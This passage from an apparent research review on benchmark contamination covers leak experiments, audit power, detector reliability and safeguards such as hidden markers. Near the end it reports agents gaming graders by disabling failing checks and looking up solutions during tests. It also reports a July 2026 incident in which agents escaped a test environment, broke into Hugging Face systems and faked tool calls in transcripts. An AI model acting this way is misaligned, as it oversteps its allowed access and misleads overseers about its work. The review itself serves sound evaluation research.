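
Between 86% and 100% of the gain carried over to the paraphrases. Most of this gain was specific to the leaked items, because accuracy rose much less on other MMLU questions. But if the paraphrases kept the original answer options, the models may have recognised those, as StableLM did on ARC.

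In the same experiment on TruthfulQA, by contrast, accuracy on questions that hadn't leaked rose by 31 to 59 points, so the models had mainly learned something about the benchmark as a whole. This fits Chandak and colleagues' finding that a model can do well on TruthfulQA by learning what its right answers look like.

Training on reworded questions can also raise scores on the originals. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) trained two models on paraphrased questions about images, using paraphrases that shared few word sequences with the originals. The models' scores on the original benchmarks were inflated. A developer could therefore train on rewordings, raise the published score and still pass a test that checks whether a model does better on the published wording than on a rewording.

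Newly written questions can reveal a leak that a rewording test misses. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng's rewording test did not detect the models trained on reworded items, but comparing those items with newly written ones showed a gap of 33.4 points.

### When the leak is an arbitrary fact

Fine-tuning on school arithmetic may improve a model's arithmetic as well as its memory of the items. Singh's LeakScale experiment avoids this ambiguity because each task depends on an arbitrary value that a private registry assigns to a key, and a model cannot work out that value through skill.

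Before testing any models, Singh ran every task with all four possible values. A task stayed in the set only if one value passed all the hidden tests and each of the others failed at least a quarter of them. Singh then split the 1,024 tasks in each programming setting into halves, one for each of a model's two adapters, and balanced the halves for program structure, the correct value and its position in the list.

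This design identifies a causal effect because it compares each task's accuracy under the adapter that was trained on its fact with its accuracy under the adapter that wasn't. The task's difficulty cancels out because the task is the same in both cases. Both adapters had the same amount and kind of training, so the general effects of fine-tuning should cancel out too. Because the split is balanced, a preference for certain values or positions can't explain the difference. But each adapter learned 512 facts, which may interfere with one another, so the result is the effect of a whole set of leaks, not of a single leak.

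Singh also tested two new versions of each task. One reworded it, and the other restructured it by renaming the database tables, columns or data fields. These are the effects of exposure, in percentage points:

| Model and setting | Original task | Reworded | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
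| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Rewording removed almost none of the effect, which averaged 6.3 points both before and after it. Restructuring reduced the average to about four points.

These results don't show that memory of a question's text usually survives rewording. Every version of a task kept the same key, and half of the training records on private facts simply paired a key with its value. A model could therefore ignore most of the task and look up the key's value.

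Still, something similar may happen with real benchmarks. CleanScore's rewordings of GSM8K keep all the numbers, and an unusual combination of numbers could identify a question much as a key does. Singh trained only one adapter for each half in each model and setting, so the experiment doesn't show how much the effects vary between training runs.

### Can rewording repair a leaked benchmark?

Benchmark authors also use rewording to repair a leaked benchmark without writing a new one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of updating a benchmark, including synonyms, translation, extra wrong options and combinations of several changes. They judged each update by two measures:

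fidelity = 1 − the share of questions on which a clean model's result changes after the update

contamination resistance = 1 − the share of updated questions on which the clean and contaminated models' results differ

High fidelity means that a clean model gets the same questions right before and after the update. High resistance means that training on the original benchmark hardly changes which updated questions a model gets right. Consider this invented example with five questions, where 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one:

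| Model and benchmark | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Contaminated model, original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Clean model, updated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Contaminated model, updated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40% |

The update's fidelity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, because the clean model's results change on Q2 and Q3. Its resistance is also 0.6, because the two models' results differ on Q1 and Q4 of the updated questions. Judged by overall scores alone, the update seems to work perfectly, since it lowers the contaminated model's score from 80% to the clean model's 40%.

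Sun and colleagues applied these measures to five benchmarks and ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They first ran three contamination detectors and kept only models that passed all of them on every benchmark. Detectors can miss leaks, so some of these models may not have been clean. The risk is smallest for RepliQA, which is newer than the models and contains questions about invented people and places. The researchers then contaminated each model by fine-tuning it on the benchmark, once mildly and once intensively.

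Sixteen of the updates aimed to preserve the questions' meaning. None of them had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged questions on every benchmark. On GSM8K, for example, resistance after mild contamination was 0.75 without an update and between 0.74 and 0.77 with one.

Requiring an improvement on every benchmark is strict, and some updates did help on particular benchmarks. Translating RepliQA into Chinese raised its resistance from 0.71 to 0.97 after mild contamination, so memorising the English version apparently gave the models little help in Chinese. But translation doesn't reliably remove the effects of contamination. Abbas and colleagues found that training on Arabic versions of MMLU questions raised scores on the English ones.

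The other four updates used a language model to write new questions based on the old ones. Sun and colleagues tried them only on ARC and MMLU, where all four had significantly higher resistance than the original questions but fidelity of only 0.66 to 0.77. For example, one ARC question asked for the products of a reaction between an acid and a base. Its replacement asked how the products compare with those of other such reactions, which is a considerably harder question.

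Some updates meant to preserve a question's meaning changed it. One added a passage about the United States to the question "At what age can you vote?", which made the original answer wrong.

Sun and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark update combines high fidelity with high resistance to contamination. But an auditor who wants a matched unseen set doesn't need high fidelity on every question, because the two sets only have to match overall.

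### Why an unchanged average isn't enough

A model that samples its answers may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 50 answers per question to estimate the solve probability, which is the probability that a sampled answer is correct.

They first measured the noise by testing the same clean Llama-2 model twice on GSM8K. With one sampled answer per question, the two runs differed on 19% of questions. With 50 answers per question, the estimated probabilities differed by only about four percentage points on average.

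If an auditor used single sampled answers, a clean model compared with itself would have a contamination resistance of only about 0.81. Sun and colleagues avoid this sampling noise on multiple-choice benchmarks by taking the option with the highest probability.

Hou and colleagues used solve probabilities to evaluate methods that leave the benchmark unchanged but alter how a contaminated model generates its answers. Researchers usually judge these methods by whether they restore the clean model's average score, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose a clean model has solve probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on two questions, and a contaminated model has 0.5 on both after one of these methods is applied. Both models average 0.5, but the contaminated model is off by 0.3 on each question.

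One published method, LNE-blocking, brought a contaminated Llama-2 model's average score to within 2.4 points of the clean model's; the gap was 32 points without it. But the method left some questions too easy for the model and made others too hard. On Hou and colleagues' question-by-question measure, where zero is a perfect match, it scored 0.293, barely better than the 0.326 for no fix.

Hou and colleagues' measure also penalizes a method that makes the contaminated model fail every question. The clean Llama-2 model never solved nearly a quarter of the GSM8K questions and rarely solved many others, so such a method would match it on the unsolved questions and come close on many more. They therefore group the questions by the clean model's solve probability and give each group equal weight. With this weighting, the hypothetical method scores 0.490, the worst of those compared.

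Although Hou and colleagues didn't test rewording as a repair, a score that stays the same after rewording may also hide many changes on individual questions, because gains and losses can cancel out. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models sometimes answer a question correctly but fail its paraphrases, and in many other cases fail the original but answer its paraphrases correctly.

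Comparing solve probabilities question by question would reveal these changes. But even identical probabilities on the two wordings wouldn't show that the model was clean, because a leak can raise both equally. Hou and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by comparing the contaminated model with a clean version of the same model, which outside auditors rarely have.

The measure provides more evidence that memory carries over between wordings. Hou and colleagues trained three models on reworded GSM8K questions and tested them on the originals. The distance between these models and the clean ones was 0.19 to 0.25, compared with 0.21 to 0.33 for models trained on the originals. These distances include losses as well as gains, so they don't show exactly how much of the inflation carried over.

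### Leaks in pretraining

In almost all the experiments where gains survived rewording, researchers planted the leak by fine-tuning, usually in a concentrated form. In CleanScore, a tenth of the training records were leaked items, and the models were tested immediately after training. An ordinary leak may be a few copies scattered through a huge pretraining set, followed by much more text. *Train Once, Answer All* and the earlier work by Bordt and colleagues show that models can forget much of such a leak. What they retain may be more or less closely tied to the wording than what models learn from a concentrated leak.

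In pretraining studies, however, the benefit of having seen test items mostly hasn't carried over to reworded versions. Schaeffer and colleagues found no gain on reworded problems, and in *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found something similar in larger models. They inserted test items into the pretraining data of models with one and eight billion parameters, randomly assigning each item between 0 and 256 copies. Training on paraphrased MMLU questions didn't help the models answer the originals. Memorization of WinoGrande items also didn't carry over between two formats, one with the blank filled in and the other multiple-choice.

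The difference could come from the stage of training or from the models' abilities. The models in CleanScore had already learned to follow instructions and could solve many of the problems, which may have helped them apply what they learned to a new wording. Ability probably isn't the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues' largest model was several times the size of any in CleanScore's leak experiments.

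The fine-tuning results show that a stable score can hide a large leak, but not how often this happens. The 76% figure therefore can't serve as a correction for commercial models. A better estimate would require planting a leak in the pretraining data of a capable model, giving the model its usual later training, and measuring the gain on both the leaked wording and new wordings.

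## When does finding no contamination count as evidence?

Opoku and Banahene trained a Qwen model on half of the items in their audit, and the audit still found no sign of exposure. A clean model could have given the same result. A null result, in which an audit finds nothing, is evidence of a clean benchmark only if the audit would probably have detected contamination. An audit's power is the probability that it detects contamination of a stated size when it is present.

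An audit's power depends on the amount of contamination, so no null result rules out every amount. An audit that would almost certainly detect that a model has seen half the test may have little chance of detecting that a model has seen 5% of it.

### How many items an audit needs

Suppose an auditor cuts each question short and checks whether the model completes it word for word. The model does this for 20% of the questions it has never seen and 40% of those it has seen. If it has seen a tenth of the benchmark, it will complete 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22% of the questions. Telling 22% from 20% is hard with only a few hundred questions.

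Shihab and colleagues calculated how hard such a task is in general. The answer depends on the number of items, m, the fraction of them the model was exposed to, α, and how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen items. They call this last quantity separability, ρ. When the model's behaviour has only a few possible outcomes, the formula is

ρ² = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability if seen − probability if unseen)² / (probability if unseen)

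In the example, completing a question contributes 0.2² / 0.2 = 0.2 to ρ², and failing to complete it contributes 0.2² / 0.8 = 0.05, so ρ² = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5.

If an audit raises a false alarm with probability τ, its power can't exceed

τ + ½ × √((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1)

When the signal is weak, the second term is roughly half of α × ρ × √m. Because of the square root, an auditor needs four times as many items to detect an exposed fraction half as large. With 100 questions and a false-alarm rate of 5%, power in the example is at most 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32, whatever method the auditor uses to analyse the completions.

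This limit doesn't apply to behaviour that never occurs on unseen items, because ρ is then infinite. When Gemini 3 Flash produced a bug's description and its fix from an identification number, that single case was strong evidence of exposure.

Most detectors reduce the model's behaviour on each item to a single score. The detector's efficacy, e, measures how well this score separates seen from unseen items:

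e = (difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items) / (standard deviation of the scores of unseen items)

Efficacy can't exceed ρ, and it falls short of ρ if the score discards useful information. In the example it is also 0.5, because a record of whether the model completed the question discards nothing. An auditor who has some items known to be seen and others known to be unseen can estimate e before the audit and plan its size:

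m ≈ (2.486 / (α × e))²

The number 2.486 is the sum of 1.645, for a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.841, for 80% power. With α = 0.1 and e = 0.5, the formula gives (2.486 / 0.05)², or about 2,470 items. GSM8K has 1,319 test items, so an auditor who used them all could reliably detect exposure only if it affected at least about 14% of the benchmark.

Shihab and colleagues also turned the formula round to find the smallest exposed fraction that an audit can detect with 80% power:

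| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | none | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

"None" means that power stays below 80% even if the model has seen the whole benchmark. With an efficacy of 0.10 and 100 items, the audit would miss full exposure about three times in four.

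These figures assume that the auditor knows the model's exact score on unseen items. In practice, the auditor estimates that score from a control set of n items, and m in the formula becomes 1 / (1/m + 1/n), which is always smaller than n. With 250 control items and an efficacy of 0.5, an auditor can't reliably detect an exposed fraction below about 31%, however large the benchmark is.

### Where the planning formula failed

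Shihab and colleagues tested the formula on 12 combinations of a small language model and a text source. For each combination, they split 1,400 passages at random into two halves and trained the model on four copies of each passage in one half. They then assembled audit sets in which a fifth of the passages came from the training half.

Nine combinations passed the validity checks. For these, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 passages, which should have provided 80% power. The actual power ranged from 1% to 74% and was clearly below 80% in all nine. The researchers could estimate how many passages were really needed in eight of the combinations, and the formula's sample size was typically about 60% of that number.

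The researchers suspect that the formula's normal approximation breaks down in such small samples and that their significance test was also too cautious, but they haven't separated the two causes. Since none of these audits had more than 72 passages, the failures don't show that the formula is wrong for an audit of 2,470 items. In another experiment, the formula gave required sizes of 208, 301 and 371 items. Each time, the audit reached 80% power at the next larger size they tested, which was 256 or 512. These results are consistent with the formula, but the tested sizes were too far apart to confirm it.

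The auditor can fix this by simulating the audit. They draw many audit sets from the scores of known seen and unseen items, run the real significance test on each, and increase the set size until at least 80% of the tests detect the exposure. They then confirm the chosen size on a separate group of items. In eight of the nine combinations, this gave a size at which the power was between 78.5% and 92%. In the ninth, the simulated power never reached 80%, so the method gave no size, whereas the formula had given 22 passages, a size at which the power was 1%.

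Simulation needs the same labelled items as the formula. Outsiders who audit a commercial model rarely have items they know it trained on, so they usually can't calculate their audit's power by either method.

### Checking the controls

A large sample doesn't help if the seen and unseen items differ in some other way. Shihab and colleagues therefore require four checks:

- A classifier that sees only the text must not be able to tell the seen items from the unseen ones.
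- Scores on unseen items must stay about the same whether or not the model has trained on the other items.
- The scores of seen and unseen items must each keep the same distribution as the exposed fraction changes.
- Near-duplicates and repeated answers to one item must count as a single item.

In six of the researchers' earlier tests, the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and a text-only classifier separated them almost perfectly (0.95, where 0.5 is chance). The researchers could still predict the power of these audits accurately, but it was mostly power to detect a difference between the texts. For two models tested on SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, audits with no seen items raised false alarms 29% and 57% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

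The items used to estimate efficacy should also match the kind of leak the auditor is worried about. The researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters on SQuAD items in four forms. They measured the difference between exposed and unexposed items in standard deviations, then subtracted the same difference in a clean version of the model. The adjusted difference averaged 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for questions with their words shuffled, and about zero for answers alone. By the planning formula, a signal of 0.70 takes about twice as many items to detect as one of 1.01, so an audit planned around exact copies could easily miss paraphrases. The comparison is rough because the paraphrased set had fewer items.

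Shihab and colleagues also devised a certificate, a lower bound on the exposed fraction that holds with 95% confidence for any detector score between 0 and 1. It allows for a margin of error on every average, and these margins were so wide that the bound was zero in all six tests, so a bound of zero is not evidence that the benchmark is clean. In the most favourable test, seen items scored 0.26 higher than unseen ones, so exposure to a fifth of the benchmark would raise its average score by about 0.05, but the combined margin for 512 audited items and 250 controls is about 0.17. Certifying exposure of 10% to 20% would take between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group.

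Training after a leak can also change how a model behaves on seen and unseen items, which may hide the signal a detector relies on.

### What CleanScore could have detected

Opoku and Banahene used simulation to measure the power of their audit. They resampled the real differences between each question's published and reworded forms, added an advantage for the published form to some of the questions that had shown no difference, and counted how often the audit detected it.

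They tried the full rule from their main audit, which requires both the observed gap and the exposure effect to differ clearly from zero, and a simple rule that considers only the observed gap. These are the detection rates in percent:

| Rule | Items audited | Control questions | GSM8K, 10-point advantage | GSM8K, 20-point advantage | ARC, 10-point advantage | ARC, 20-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
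| Simple | 200 | none | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Full | 200 | 60 (GSM8K), 40 (ARC) | 5 | 58 | 11 | 64 |
| Full | 200 | 200 | 13 | 91 | 36 | 100 |
| Full | 800 | 200 | 58 | 100 | 87 | 100 |

The second row shows the audit the researchers ran. On GSM8K, its full rule would find nothing 95% of the time if the model had a ten-point advantage, and more than 99% of the time if it had none. A null result is almost equally likely in both cases, so it is hardly any evidence against a ten-point advantage. The rule's strength is its low false-alarm rate, which was at most 0.4% of audits when the researchers planted no advantage.

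The simple rule would miss a ten-point advantage on GSM8K only 4% of the time, so a null result is strong evidence against a gap that large. But it would miss a five-point advantage about half the time. The rule also can't separate exposure from the form gap. If the rewordings happened to be easier than the originals, they could hide a real effect of exposure.

With only 100 items, the simple rule never detected an advantage of ten points or less. For audits of fewer than 200 items, Opoku and Banahene use a more cautious interval, which extends 27 points either side of the estimate with 100 items.

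Low power helps explain why the audit missed the leak in the Qwen model. Most of the gain from the leak carried over to the new wordings, and only half of the audited items had leaked, so the estimated gap rose by 3.3 points, while the smallest gap the simple rule could reliably detect in that model was about 5.7 points.

### Three detectors on models with known training data

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three detectors on 25 models. In 335 cases they had a record of whether the model had trained on the data, and the detectors were right in 201 of them, or 60%. The totals for each method come from adding up their results, with inconclusive answers counted as not correct:

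| Method | Correct | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | Needs an unseen set of the same kind |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | Needs far more text than a benchmark contains |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Can't tell a benchmark's training questions from its test questions |

LLM Dataset Inference combines several measures of how probable each text is to the model. It then tests whether the suspect texts look more like training data, on average, than a set of texts the model hasn't seen. Pooling many texts helps because each one gives only a weak signal.

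This method was right in 28 of 32 cases when the two sets came from the same source. It did worse on real benchmarks, where Zarzecki and colleagues compared each benchmark's training questions with its test questions. It wrongly indicated that all three versions of OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark, probably because those questions differ from the test questions in style or difficulty. It also failed to detect exposure in any of seven medical models that had trained on questions from MedQA, a medical exam.

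Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is meant for auditors who have no unseen set. The auditor trains a language model to imitate the suspect texts and uses it to generate new endings for them, which serve as the unseen set. The auditor then tests whether adding the audited model's token probabilities distinguishes real endings from generated ones better than the text alone does.

A generator trained on 2,000 documents produced poor imitations, which a text-only classifier could easily recognise. The method failed to detect any of the 16 training sets in the first group of tests, so its null results there had no value as evidence. Having too little data was part of the problem. When the researchers used imitations from a generator trained on nearly the full collections, the number of correct results out of 32 rose from 12 to 23.

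CoDeC places another item from the same dataset before each text and checks whether the model then assigns the text a higher or lower probability. Its score is the share of texts whose probability falls. As in the audit by Lau and colleagues, worse predictions with extra context are a sign of memorization. A dataset counts as contaminated if it scores above 80% and as clean if it scores below 60%.

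*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoDeC and reported that it separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 where 0.5 is chance. But the unseen datasets were newer than the models and came from different sources than the seen ones. When Zarzecki and colleagues tested CoDeC on seen and unseen texts from the same source, it flagged all 32 sets, half of them wrongly.

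These results are compatible because CoDeC responds to familiarity with a kind of text. Zawalski and colleagues found that training a model on some MMLU questions also raised its CoDeC score on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. They acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data. Adding more examples wouldn't solve this problem, because the score is already stable with 100.

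Zarzecki and colleagues ran all three methods with default settings, and tuning might improve the results. Shihab and colleagues have proposed testing whether efficacy, measured beforehand, would have predicted these failures, but they haven't yet run the test.

### Null results on items the models had seen

*Excess Separability* looks for signs of memorization in a model's activations, the internal values it computes at each layer. A simple classifier, called a probe, learns to tell suspect items from unseen ones by their activations. If the model has memorized the suspect items, the probe's accuracy should change from layer to layer in a way that differences between the texts can't explain. To measure the effect of the texts alone, Braun splits the unseen items into two groups that differ in wording about as much as the suspect and unseen items do. The method then subtracts the probe's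 results on these two groups as a baseline.

Braun tried this on two models from Oren and colleagues. The models' training data contained randomly selected test items from PiQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, with each item appearing seven times for one model and 50 times for the other. Braun audited each model twice, once with only the start of each item and once with the whole item. One of the four audits gave a significant result (p = 0.0075).

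That calculation treated the baseline as exact, although it depends on how the unseen items happen to be split. When Braun repeated the split eight times for each audit, the baseline varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the statistic would vary by chance. For the significant result the ratio was 1.31, so the total spread was √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times as wide as the test had assumed. This lowers the result from about 2.4 standard deviations above zero to about 1.5. Braun's own correction raises the p-value to 0.0745.

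There were other reasons to doubt the significant result. It came from the model that had seen the items seven times, not the one that had seen them 50 times. The same model gave a result in the opposite direction when shown only the start of each item.

After the correction, none of the four audits found contamination, although every model had trained on the items. Braun also found none in four audits of Pythia models on passages from the Pile that had appeared about once in their training data. In simulations, the method detects contamination 80% of the time when memory changes the probe's accuracy by one or two percentage points, but nobody has measured how many copies of an item would produce a change of that size. Braun therefore asks auditors to report a detection floor with every null result, meaning the smallest number of copies that the test detects 80% of the time.

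The order test by Oren and colleagues may be able to detect far fewer copies, since it reliably detected ten in a model of the same size.

### How much a good null result can rule out

Optimists about audits can reply that most of these failures came from poor controls or small samples. LLM Dataset Inference was usually right when it had a valid unseen set. An audit can also put an upper limit on the contamination it may have missed, which is more useful than reporting only that it found none.

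Some of these limits are already fairly tight. Opoku and Banahene audited ten combinations of model and benchmark. The interval for the advantage on the published wording ended at about five points or less in four of them, and at no more than 21 points in the rest. These limits don't cover gains that carry over to new wordings.

A matched unseen set can also reveal those gains. Suppose a model scores 90% on both GSM8K's 1,319 test items and GSM1k's 1,205 new ones. The margin of error for the difference is about 2.3 points, so inflation much larger than that would be unlikely. This holds only if the two sets are equally hard and exposure hasn't also raised the score on the new items.

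Limiting the exposed fraction also requires assuming that the model completes exposed benchmark questions as often as questions from a planted leak. Suppose a model is known to complete 20% of unseen questions and 60% of those it saw in a planted leak. If it completes 20.5% of a 5,000-question benchmark, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 21.4%. The exposed fraction is then at most (21.4 − 20) / (60 − 20), or about 4%.

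But a planted leak is often much heavier than an ordinary one. If the model would complete only 25% of the questions that appeared in its ordinary training data, the same audit result would be consistent with exposure to up to 29% of the benchmark. The auditor can't tell from the audit which limit applies, so the reliability of an upper limit on exposure depends on how closely the planted leak resembles an ordinary one. Comparing scores on matched seen and unseen items avoids assuming this resemblance because it measures score inflation directly.

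## What a benchmark and a reported score should have to show

Developers and benchmark authors know things that outside auditors often can't find out, such as where the questions came from and whether the model could search the web during the test. Several recent proposals would have them publish this information or build safeguards into a benchmark before release.

### Five routes to a contaminated score

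*Benchmark Contamination* distinguishes five routes by which an answer can reach a model:

| What reaches the model | Example | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| The item itself | A web crawl for training data picks up a public question and its answer | Keeping the item private, or removing copies from the training data |
| The source document | The test is private, but its authors wrote it from published medical case reports that the model trained on | Tracking sources, and writing questions that need evidence from several of them |
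| The later outcome | A question asks the model to predict which gene causes a disease, but the model trained on papers announcing the discovery | Asking about things nobody knew at the model's training cutoff |
| The general pattern | A word problem is new, but the model trained on many with the same structure | Changing names and numbers and reporting both scores, or generating fresh questions by a published procedure |
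| Answers found during the test | An agent finds the solution online or in the test's own files | Removing answers from the files, blocking network access and reviewing transcripts |

Rewordings and translations of an item belong to the first route, because keeping the benchmark private would have prevented them too.

Keeping the questions private does not address the other four. Suppose a hospital writes 500 private questions from published case reports. The reports are still on the web, later papers may reveal the outcomes, and the training data may contain thousands of questions of the same kind. An agent with a search tool could also find the original reports during the test.

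Training on the case reports undermines a claim that the model can diagnose patients from evidence, but not a claim that it knows the medical literature.

Each of the three standards for a clean benchmark covers only some of these routes. A benchmark passes the provenance standard if a search finds no copies of its items, but the model may still have trained on the source documents or may find answers during the test. It passes the score-comparison standard if the model scores the same on new questions. But the same prior knowledge would help with new questions that come from the same sources or have the same structure, so equal scores mainly rule out memory of particular items.

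Song and colleagues would accept a benchmark if models never scored systematically higher on damaged questions than on intact ones, but a model that remembers only the exact wording could still pass this test.

### Answers found during a test

A benchmark can be clean only for a particular model, and if the model has tools, only for a particular run. *Benchmark Contamination* treats only the fifth route as specific to a run, and argues that benchmark authors can assess the other four once, at release. But those four also depend on the model. For example, a question about an undiscovered gene is no longer clean for a later model trained on the discovery.

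*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent that searches the web before answering, handled a question from the medical exam MedQA. The agent opened a page on the study site Chegg that contained the answer, then abandoned its earlier reasoning and gave the answer from the page.

They ran this agent on six medical benchmarks and used a language model to judge whether the pages it opened revealed the answers. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent found answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. The share was between 1% and 8% on the other five benchmarks.

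The effect on the score was much smaller. The agent got about 95% of those 507 questions right and 85% of the rest. If it would have got 85% of the 507 right without finding the answers, finding them added about 0.24 × (95 − 85) = 2.4 points.

Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation at 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. That matches the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where its searches returned no suspicious web addresses. But they detected the answer in its search results for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points. The questions with and without suspicious addresses may differ in difficulty.

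Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so even this much exposure could raise the score only slightly.

Blocking the leaked pages and rerunning the affected questions measures the effect of contamination better than marking those questions wrong. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, after an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent results. Claude still solved eight of the 11 in the rerun, and its score fell by 0.24 points, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points.

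Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old transcripts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. Agents succeeded by finding existing solutions in at least 0.3% of Cybench transcripts and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents looked up newer versions of the code. Hamin and Edelman count grader gaming separately. An agent that disables a failing check, for example, exploits the scoring without learning the answer.

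They recommend transcript review, but an incident in July 2026 showed its limits. While OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, the agents escaped the test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, OpenAI first reported that the agents had gone there to find test solutions. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later found no connection between those systems and the test's targets.

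The agents already had a way to get the answers without the break-in, because within hours they had worked out how the benchmark generates them, which is possible from its published code. It isn't known whether this changed any reported score. The investigators also estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. A transcript from inside the test environment is therefore weak evidence that the agents stayed inside it, and *Benchmark Contamination* recommends monitoring the environment's boundary separately.

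### A disclosure form for each score

*Benchmark Contamination* proposes a form with four fields, to accompany every published score:

- separate results for parts of the test, such as rare and common diseases
- the testing software, number of attempts and computing budget
- the status of each of the five routes: controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable
- whether anyone can generate new questions by a published procedure.

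"Unknown" is a valid entry, but the developer or evaluator should add whether nobody could check, nobody did check, or the information is confidential.

The form relies on honest and careful reporting. Even the paper's own example marks answers found during the test as "controlled", although nobody monitored the boundary, so the entry should be "unknown" under the form's rules. The accompanying software flags the error.

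Two coders who had not helped design the scheme tested whether outsiders could apply its categories to existing documents. For the first capability score in each document, they recorded whether the document fully reported, partly reported or omitted each of eight items. Their agreement was measured with weighted kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In the 29 documents of the main analysis, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder recoded five documents, the agreement between the two sets of codes was 0.84.

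Kappa can be low even when coders usually agree. For source documents, the coders gave the same code 79% of the time, but kappa was 0.00 because almost every code was "absent". For answers found during the test, their codes matched in only 55% of documents. Ten of the 18 remaining disagreements were about whether this route applied. The form now includes a rule for deciding that, but the rule is untested.

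One of the paper's authors settled the disagreements, which left 38 documents. These are the shares that fully reported each kind of information:

| Information | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Separate results for parts of the test | 39% |
| Testing software and budget | 13% |
| Whether new questions can be generated | 11% |
| Controls against copied items | 5% |
| Controls against finding answers during the test | 5% (1 of the 21 where it applied) |

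No document covered all five routes, and none of the 12 system cards fully reported any item on the list. But the coders considered only one evaluation per document, so controls on other benchmarks didn't count.

### A randomly withheld twin

*Excess Separability* recommends that benchmark authors withhold a random part of the benchmark at release. This would spare later auditors the work of matching new questions to old ones. The withheld questions could go to auditors who agree not to redistribute them. The paper also recommends canary strings, which ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU lack.

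The main drawback is the work of writing questions that the public can't use. The withheld questions may also stop being private once evaluators send them to a commercial model, and the comparison still doesn't detect score inflation that affects both sets.

### Hidden markers

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) hides markers among the published questions. It adds a distinctive phrase, such as an invitation to trust one's intuition, to some questions and lists the same randomly chosen option as the answer to each of those questions. A model that trains on the benchmark may learn to choose that option whenever the phrase appears. In one demonstration, Llama 2 chose the marked option 9.2% of the time before training on the benchmark and 97.5% after a single pass through it.

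One phrase isn't enough, because on a test with ten options, a clean model that falls back on a favourite option when unsure has a 10% chance of favouring the marked one. Cheng and colleagues therefore use several phrases and draw the marked option for each at random. The auditor finds the model's most frequent answer to each phrase and counts how many match the marked options.

For a clean model, each match has a probability of 1/10 whatever the model's habits, because the authors drew the options at random. With eight phrases, the probability of at least seven matches is

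8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 0.00000073

or about one in 1.4 million. At least one match, by contrast, would occur 57% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues trained five open models on marked versions of two multiple-choice benchmarks. In the test with eight phrases, every trained model matched at least seven, and no clean model matched more than one. The auditor can calculate the false-alarm rate exactly, without a clean copy of the model or any unseen questions.

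The markers are not guaranteed to catch a leak. These models trained on the whole benchmark, but a few copies scattered through pretraining might not teach a model the markers. Rewording could also remove the marker phrases, and a developer who recognised them could filter them out. As with the order test, a positive result doesn't show how much the leak raised the score.

The marker questions also complicate scoring. In the experiments, they made up a tenth of the test set, and most of their listed answers were wrong. Evaluators have to exclude them from the score without revealing which questions they are.

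### Answer keys with a ceiling

Ishida and colleagues proposed in 2025 that benchmark authors put randomness into the answer key, so that a clean model can't score above a known ceiling. One way is to write questions with several correct answers and publish only one, chosen at random. For example, a question might ask for one solution of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, and the key would list only 3, although 2 is also correct.

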